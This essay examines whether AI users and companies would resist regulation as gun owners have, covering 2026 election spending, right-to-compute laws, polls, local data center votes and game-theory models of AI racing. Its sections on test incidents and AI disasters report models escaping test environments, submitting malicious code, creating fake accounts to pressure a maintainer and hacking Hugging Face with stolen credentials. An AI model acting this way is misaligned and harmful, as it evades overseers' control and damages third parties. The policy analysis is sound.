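By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, CNBC reported. Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. But a super PAC can get such a record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

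The AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found. One explanation, from Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen, is that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI systems that might take people's jobs. A candidate in a close race might not want help from an unpopular industry.

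Their largest expense in a competitive general-election race was the $4.8 million that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. But Democrats won control of Congress that day, so many of those Republicans might have lost without any AI money. The same problem makes it hard to say how many Democrats lost their seats over guns in 1994.

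AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The right to compute

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law. The law lets the state restrict people's lawful use of their own computing equipment only when the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. It ties this protection to the rights to property and free expression. It also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

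Supporters have tried to spread the idea. Legislators in New Hampshire proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state lawmakers, has published a version for other states to copy.

These laws use the language of rights much as gun owners do, but Montana's law protects computer owners less than *Bruen* protects gun owners. Unlike a state defending a gun law, Montana could justify a limit on computing with evidence of danger, if the danger was serious enough and the limit went no further than necessary. A future legislature could also repeal the law, and the law does not bind Congress.

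The law would not have helped the people who wanted to keep GPT-4o, because it restrains the government and their dispute was with the company that owned the model and the computers it ran on. It would do more for someone with an open-weight model at home or for the owner of a data center.

### After the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages about violence. Its staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

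When this became public, Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and complained that they had not brought any substantial new safety measures. Within days OpenAI promised to report worrying accounts to the police more readily, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and get better at catching banned users who open new accounts, as the shooter had done. Altman later apologized to the town.

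OpenAI made these promises just over two weeks after the shooting, without waiting for a new law. Canada's 2020 gun ban had also bypassed Parliament, but a company can withdraw a promise more easily than a government can withdraw a ban. The new policy also reduces users' privacy, because its lower threshold means the police will see more conversations, including those of people who would never have hurt anyone.

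### AI agents that left their test environments

The accidents of 2026 that most alarmed people inside the industry happened during testing and research. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the case in its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and says no harm resulted.

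In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had already announced a two-week pause in some training in August. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI says it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

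Colt had similarly suspended civilian AR-15 sales after the Stockton shooting, but its customers lost a product they wanted. OpenAI's pauses applied to research and training, so ChatGPT users kept the models they already had and had little reason to protest.

Governments responded more slowly. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Some lawyers think this kind of testing falls under the research exemption in the European Union's AI law.

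### Calls to slow down

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Wu, signers had to prove where they worked, for example with a company email address. One signer was roon, who had wanted GPT-4o gone.

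Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei does not support a general pause, but in November he proposed legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

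David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. He meant that the leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He has a point, since a rich company can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a small one. But the plan is aimed at frontier labs, including Anthropic, and the waiting period would hurt the leading lab most.

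Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) distrust the companies for a different reason. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, they argue that warnings of catastrophe work as advertising, because a product that could destroy civilization must be very powerful, and that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. This may well describe some of the industry's earlier statements, but it explains the events of 2026 less convincingly, because a government institute reported one of the incidents and OpenAI gave up 11 days of work on its best models.

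Supporting a slowdown is also easier for companies than accepting a law, and not all of them have behaved consistently. OpenAI's chief executive backed Amodei's call in September, while its president was one of the main funders of a campaign for light regulation.

### Votes against data centers

Opponents of AI had their clearest success in local votes on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

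Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance and two other towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and three others banned all data centers. One community in Wisconsin will now vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. Some of the votes in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens, not elected officials, had started more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters overall sided against data centers. These were mostly places where people were already upset enough to demand a vote, so the national figure would probably be lower. But opposition extends beyond these places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

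Voters' reasons had little to do with AI agents escaping from tests. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people kept bringing up their utility bills. Others worried about water, noise and air pollution. Memphis residents had already been fighting over pollution from a data center owned by Musk's company xAI.

The anger also reached national politics. Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" before winning a Senate seat in Ohio. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping Democrats in key races.

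Luccioni and LaCroix describe a wider movement, including halts to data center construction in places as different as San Francisco and Thailand, protests in India, Britain and France, and a few attacks on property. They think much of the movement is confused, because "AI" covers so many technologies that a protest or law against all of them cannot work. The data center measures mostly avoid this problem. A 25-megawatt limit applies to a particular kind of building, so nobody has to define AI to enforce it.

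### What the polls show

Americans want more regulation of AI, and the parties disagree about it less than decades of fighting over guns might suggest. The table shows results from four surveys. The last row measures distrust of the government, not support for rules.

| Survey | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, December 2025 | There should be more regulation of AI | 63% | 59% |
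| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | The government has done too little about AI | 77% | 53% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Advanced models should go through a formal review before release | 76% | 64% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% |

The gap between the parties depends heavily on the wording of the question. When Navigator Research asked about regulation in general, Democrats were only four points ahead. They were 24 points ahead in the figures that ScienceBlog reports from the survey behind Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but that question had people judge the government, and Republicans may have been reluctant to criticize a Republican administration. The AI Policy Institute, whose results appear in Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about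 AI?*, favors stricter rules, so its wording may have encouraged support.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows how quickly confidence in the government to regulate AI can shift after a change of president. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. By February 2026, under Trump, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. Someone who doubts that the government will regulate AI well can still want regulation.

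The parties are more divided when other countries are involved. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

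Using AI does not seem to turn people against regulating it. Navigator Research found that most users and most non-users supported more regulation, as did even most people with a favorable view of AI. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that more Americans were using AI than before but that their opinion of it had worsened. People with a strong gun-owner identity, by contrast, tend to oppose gun laws.

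Few voters saw AI as a priority by mid-2026. Nearly eight in ten voters told Fox News in May that regulating it was extremely or very urgent. But when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people to rate 39 issues, AI came 29th, although it had risen more than any other issue, according to Rogelberg. The survey was done in June or earlier, before the summer's accidents and the votes on data centers.

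## Would an AI disaster produce the same defence?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials to get into its servers, according to Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The damage was limited, but Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

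Many people called the attack a warning shot, an AI accident serious enough to alarm the public but small enough to recover from. Within days, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes three California and federal proposals for emergency action, none of which was law by late November.

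The attack is a poor test of whether AI users would defend AI the way gun owners defend guns. Ordinary users lost nothing, and the bill threatened them only if the government someday used it. A disaster that led to a serious attempt to restrict AI would be a better test.

### What users would lose

A government that bans a gun has to either let owners keep it or collect it from each of them. Most AI users have nothing for a government to collect, because they use a hosted service that a company runs on its own computers and can switch off for everyone at once. Nobody can stockpile a hosted service before a ban, and regulators would deal with a few companies instead of millions of households. This makes opposition to AI regulation more likely to collapse after a disaster, because opponents could not keep what they had and wait for a friendlier government.

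But a shutdown could also make users angrier. Unlike the 1994 assault-weapons ban, which let owners keep guns they already had, a ban on a hosted model would take it from every user on the same day. Users who wanted GPT-4o back organized within days of losing it.

Open-weight models are more like guns, because people can download them and run them without the maker's permission. A copy costs little or nothing, so a surge of downloads before a ban could be much larger than any surge in gun purchases. But downloading a model shows less commitment than buying a gun, and it would earn the developer no money. The government would then not know how many copies exist, just as Canada does not know how many of its banned guns exist. However, the largest models need expensive hardware, so many people who downloaded one could not run it at home.

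### Identity and organization

More than a billion people use AI, but few choose candidates based on AI policy. Most users probably think of AI much as they think of a search engine, and polls show that most American users want more regulation. AI users have little like the NRA's clubs and magazine to help them form a shared identity, though those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had begun to form one.

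A ban on AI could give its users a political identity they don't have yet. Some gun owners think attacks on gun ownership made them a political group. AI users who have little else in common would share a grievance if their assistants all stopped working at once.

AI users have no equivalent of the NRA to turn such a grievance into lasting pressure, but AI companies can reach their users every day. In March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, the company showed American users a message urging them to call Congress, and calls flooded House offices. A committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and the House passed it 352 to 65 six days later. After the bill became law, President Trump delayed enforcing it, so a service's popularity may protect it even after its campaign in Congress fails.

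The AI industry's super PACs also have plenty of money, which would help them stay active after the public lost interest. The 2026 elections suggest that this money has much less effect in close races when few voters care about the cause.

### Businesses that depend on AI

Businesses may defend AI more effectively than individual users would. A firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents would lose money from the first day they were shut down, and it could tell its representatives in Congress how much. Banks, hospitals and retailers already have trade associations with lobbyists.

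The government might also want to protect the industry. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that administrations of both parties increasingly see frontier AI as critical to the economy and national security. After a disaster, the government might help AI companies with emergency services, loans or contracts. Trout also notes that a government is less likely to bail out an industry it expects to punish with regulation. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in how the industry manages these risks.

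But business customers would not always side with AI developers. If a hospital's AI system failed and patients sued, the hospital would have good reason to blame the developer and support a law that made the developer pay.

### Rights, parties and veto points

Gun owners can use the Second Amendment to ask a court to strike down a popular law, but AI users have no equivalent right. Montana's right-to-compute law is much weaker. Companies could argue that limits on what a model may write violate freedom of speech, but that argument would be weaker against a rule about safety testing. Without a constitutional right like the Second Amendment, the defence of AI is more likely to fail in court. This matters less in Congress, where the NRA was winning before the Supreme Court recognized an individual right to own a gun.

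AI also lacks a party that reliably defends it. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes how the Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money from states that got in the way of AI's expansion. Congress rejected the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

Party positions on AI could change quickly after a disaster, as the New South Wales Liberals' reversal on gun laws after the Bondi Beach attack shows. If a Democratic president proposed a sweeping AI law, Republicans might defend AI users, and Democrats might do the same if a Republican president proposed one.

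A federal AI bill would face the same veto points as a gun bill, including the Senate's 60-vote rule. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international rules, but a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents can bypass Congress with orders, as Trump did in June 2026 when he set up a framework for vetting AI models, but the next president can revoke them.

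Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people if Congress does not act. States may have more influence over AI than over guns. Guns cross state lines easily, which weakens strict state laws, but an AI company that sells one service nationwide may find it simpler to follow a large state's rules everywhere. Companies that dislike those rules therefore have a strong reason to seek a weaker national law that overrides them.

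### A divided industry

Gun owners could punish a gun company that broke with the NRA. In 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration to add safety locks and put new conditions on its dealers. Gun owners boycotted the company, and its sales fell sharply. AI users do not seem to have similarly punished Anthropic for supporting regulation. Several other AI company heads have also called for a slowdown, while gun-rights leaders rarely called for comparable restraint. Rival AI super PACs have also opposed each other in elections.

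*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models how such divisions affect a series of battles between a movement to restrict AI that replaces people and a movement to deploy AI freely. Each side divides its strength among its parts, and the conflict ends when one side has lost everything. The table applies the paper's formula to an AI industry with twice the reformers' total strength, a ratio chosen for illustration.

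| Reformers | AI industry | Reformers' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| United | United | 33% |
| Split into three | United | 17% |
| United | Split into three | 42% |
| Split into three | Split into three | 11% |

A divided industry helps reformers only if reformers are less divided. When both sides are split, the conflict takes more battles to settle, so the weaker side is less likely to win by luck. Reformers are divided now. Many opponents of data centers care about utility bills, while others want to stop AI systems that could escape human control.

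A disaster could also unite the industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, power companies realized that their reputations depended on one another. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging evidence began to come out, other nuclear companies pressed the two to settle, according to Trout. The industry also created its own inspection body and a jointly owned insurer. AI companies could create similar bodies and offer them to Congress as a substitute for a law.

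### Would a disaster bring regulation at all?

People who study AI risk disagree about whether a disaster would lead to serious regulation. lc, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022) that it would, and cites Three Mile Island as a precedent. The accident caused no confirmed deaths, but activists then won rules that made new nuclear plants too expensive to be worth building. COVID killed millions but did much less to change policy. lc thinks this is because people saw the pandemic as a natural event, whereas they could blame an AI disaster on a large and already unpopular company.

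The nuclear example is weaker than lc suggests, because American utilities had been canceling reactors for several years before the accident. But Trout describes a similar backlash in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when nearly all of the country's reactors shut down for several years.

People may also disagree about whether AI caused the disaster, as some comments on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* point out. One commenter imagines a nuclear explosion that experts blame variously on AI, human hackers and thieves, with no convincing answer until the news has moved on. Current law may not do much to settle the cause. State AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026).

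Another commenter thinks the result depends on hardware. Bans on strong encryption failed because any computer can run it. If dangerous AI needs rare and expensive chips, regulation could work about as well as it did for nuclear reactors.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. The event has to be likely, happen early enough, make a strong impression, come suddenly and surprise people. The public also has to blame AI and turn against further development, and advocates need a policy ready. A 2015 cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the American Southeast and got far more attention, though it did no physical damage. Even after an attack like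 that, companies could argue that the country needed more AI to defend itself.

Other doubters stress that a disaster's effect depends on preparation. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, points out that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many experts thought COVID might have come from a laboratory. By contrast, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster will move people to act only if they understand its significance beforehand. *Preparing for a warning shot* considers warning shots more likely than early AI safety writers assumed, but says almost nobody is preparing for one. The gun record supports this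 emphasis on preparation, since Australian campaigners had their reforms ready before Port Arthur.

Some philosophers have proposed using accidents to win a ban on advanced AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred object in *Automation and Its Discontents* that it may be wrong to let preventable accidents happen for this purpose. They also doubt that it would work, since companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. They think mass job losses would be harder to dismiss and would bring labor unions into the campaign. Unions already have dues-paying members, so they could keep up pressure for longer than people briefly shocked by an accident.

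Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Many of the doubters want governments to stop companies from building AI smarter than humans, so even a strict licensing law could fail to satisfy them. They worry mainly that the public will be indifferent, confused or distracted. Few of them discuss whether AI users would organize against a new law.

### A model in which disasters do not slow the race

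Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which began as a December 2025 paper, gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a disaster would slow AI developers. Two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all the mental work humans can. Suppose a safe system is worth *V*, the chance that it is safe is *p*, and deploying it costs *I*. If it is unsafe, each rival loses *D*. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

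- For the rival that deploys first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- For the other rival: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The second rival also loses *D* because the catastrophe affects everyone. The advantage of going first is the difference between the two payoffs, *pV* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*. Each rival therefore wants to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*p*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. The next table shows this with the invented values *V* = 60, *p* = 0.5 and *I* = 10.

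| Expected payoff | Before a warning shot (*D* = 100) | After it (*D* = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −30 | −80 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −50 | −100 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 20 | 20 |

If a warning shot convinced both rivals that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought, the advantage of going first would not change. Both would still race, even though each expected to lose by deploying. If each also thought its own system was safer than its rival's, the warning shot would speed up the race, because beating a careless competitor would seem more important.

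The model assumes that if one developer waits, the other will deploy anyway. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than −30. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He answers that the RAND model applies before a race begins, while his applies once one is under way. A disaster might still change the outcome if it persuaded each rival that the other would stop.

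Tan also assumes that the two rivals are identical, that the winner takes nearly everything, and that a catastrophe hurts both equally. Equal harm makes sense for the end of civilization but not for a smaller accident, which could bring lawsuits and lost customers to only one company. A warning shot could also make developers less confident in their own systems. If *p* fell from 0.5 to 0.25, a system would have to be worth 40 instead of 20 before either rival wanted to deploy it first.

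Tan accepts that a disaster could slow the race if it led governments to penalize unsafe deployment or make the winner share the gains. His result describes what developers would do if the law stayed the same, so it does not contradict lc's prediction that the law would change. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 suggests that accidents can affect developers, though only briefly in that case.

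### A hospital failure and two possible laws

Suppose AI agents that manage drug orders and operating schedules fail at 200 American hospitals on the same day. The hospitals turn away ambulances for three days, 40 patients die, and investigators trace the failure to one developer's model. This disaster would be sudden and frightening, and people would know that AI had caused it.

Congress could respond with a narrow rule requiring hospitals to have staff approve any change an AI agent made to a drug order and to keep backup systems that worked without AI. Or it could consider a broad law requiring a licence for anyone who trained, hosted or ran a powerful model, including a downloaded open-weight model. Unlicensed services would go offline until regulators approved them.

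The table uses the same arithmetic as the earlier example of the intensity gap. All the numbers are invented, and every adult takes a side.

| Proposal and time | Support | Share of supporters who act | Active supporters per 100 adults | Oppose | Share of opponents who act | Active opponents per 100 adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital rule, just after | 85% | 6% | 5.1 | 15% | 4% | 0.6 |
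| Hospital rule, six months later | 82% | 2% | 1.6 | 18% | 4% | 0.7 |
| Licensing law, just after | 65% | 6% | 3.9 | 35% | 8% | 2.8 |
| Licensing law, six months later | 55% | 2% | 1.1 | 45% | 8% | 3.6 |

In both cases, 6% of supporters act at first and only 2% are still active six months later. The hospital rule survives this drop because it has few opponents, most of whom have little to lose. The licensing law starts with 1.1 more active supporters than active opponents per 100 adults but ends up with 2.5 fewer, although a majority still supports it.

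The assumption that 8% of the licensing law's opponents would act may be much too high. In the campaign to keep GPT-4o, 6,270 accounts posted, equal to roughly 1% or 2% of the people probably still using the model each day near the end, though people can also act without posting. If 2% of opponents acted, there would be 0.9 active opponents per 100 adults after six months, slightly fewer than the law's active supporters. The two sides would have equal numbers if about 2.4% of opponents acted.

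Losing every unlicensed AI service would probably anger people more than losing one model, so the true rate could be higher. The calculation also understates pressure from businesses, because a hospital chain's lobbyist is counted as one person. Individual users might not be able to defeat the licensing law on their own, but they could with businesses' support.

The hospital rule would probably break the opposition. Hospitals would dislike the cost but would also want to prevent another failure, and most AI companies would have little reason to fight the rule. The licensing law is more likely to strengthen the opposition. People would have a reason to download open-weight models before the law took effect, and small developers could say that the largest companies wanted to shut them out. Some of those large companies might support the law, which would weaken the opposition.

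But the hospital rule could leave the same AI agents running banks and power grids, so the next disaster might happen in an industry it did not cover. Opponents could also call the rule the first step toward licensing everyone, much as the NRA did with the gun bill of 1934.

### What to measure after a real disaster

Researchers could test these predictions after a real disaster if they had already recorded the normal level of each measure below.

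| Measure | Possible sign of hardening | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Daily downloads of open-weight models | Downloads rise above the expected level when lawmakers propose a ban | Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, and new releases cause jumps |
| Paid memberships in groups that defend AI use | More paying members a year later than before the disaster | Free sign-ups and groups' own claims |
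| PAC money within 60 days, on both sides | Opponents of regulation raise more than usual and gain on its supporters | Nearby elections, and nonprofits that do not name their donors |
| Bills and laws that loosen or tighten AI rules over the next year | More loosening laws than in earlier years | Bills that never get a vote |

Falling memberships or donations would suggest breaking, especially if a tightening law then passed with votes from the industry's former allies.

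The timing of downloads would help show why people wanted the models. If downloads rose before anyone proposed a ban, curiosity would be a more likely explanation than fear of losing access. As with gun purchases, even a surge caused by a proposed ban would not prove that opposition had hardened.

The 60-day limit on PAC money makes it easier to separate donations prompted by the disaster from those prompted by later events. Researchers should compare donations in that period with those in the same 60 days of the previous election cycle, because donations rise before elections. They should also check after a year whether any increase lasted.

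Researchers could have independent readers classify each AI law, as Poliquin and colleagues did for gun laws, but some would still be hard to classify. A federal law that set modest safety rules and overrode all state rules would tighten regulation in states that had none and loosen it in California, so researchers would need to record its effect in each state separately.
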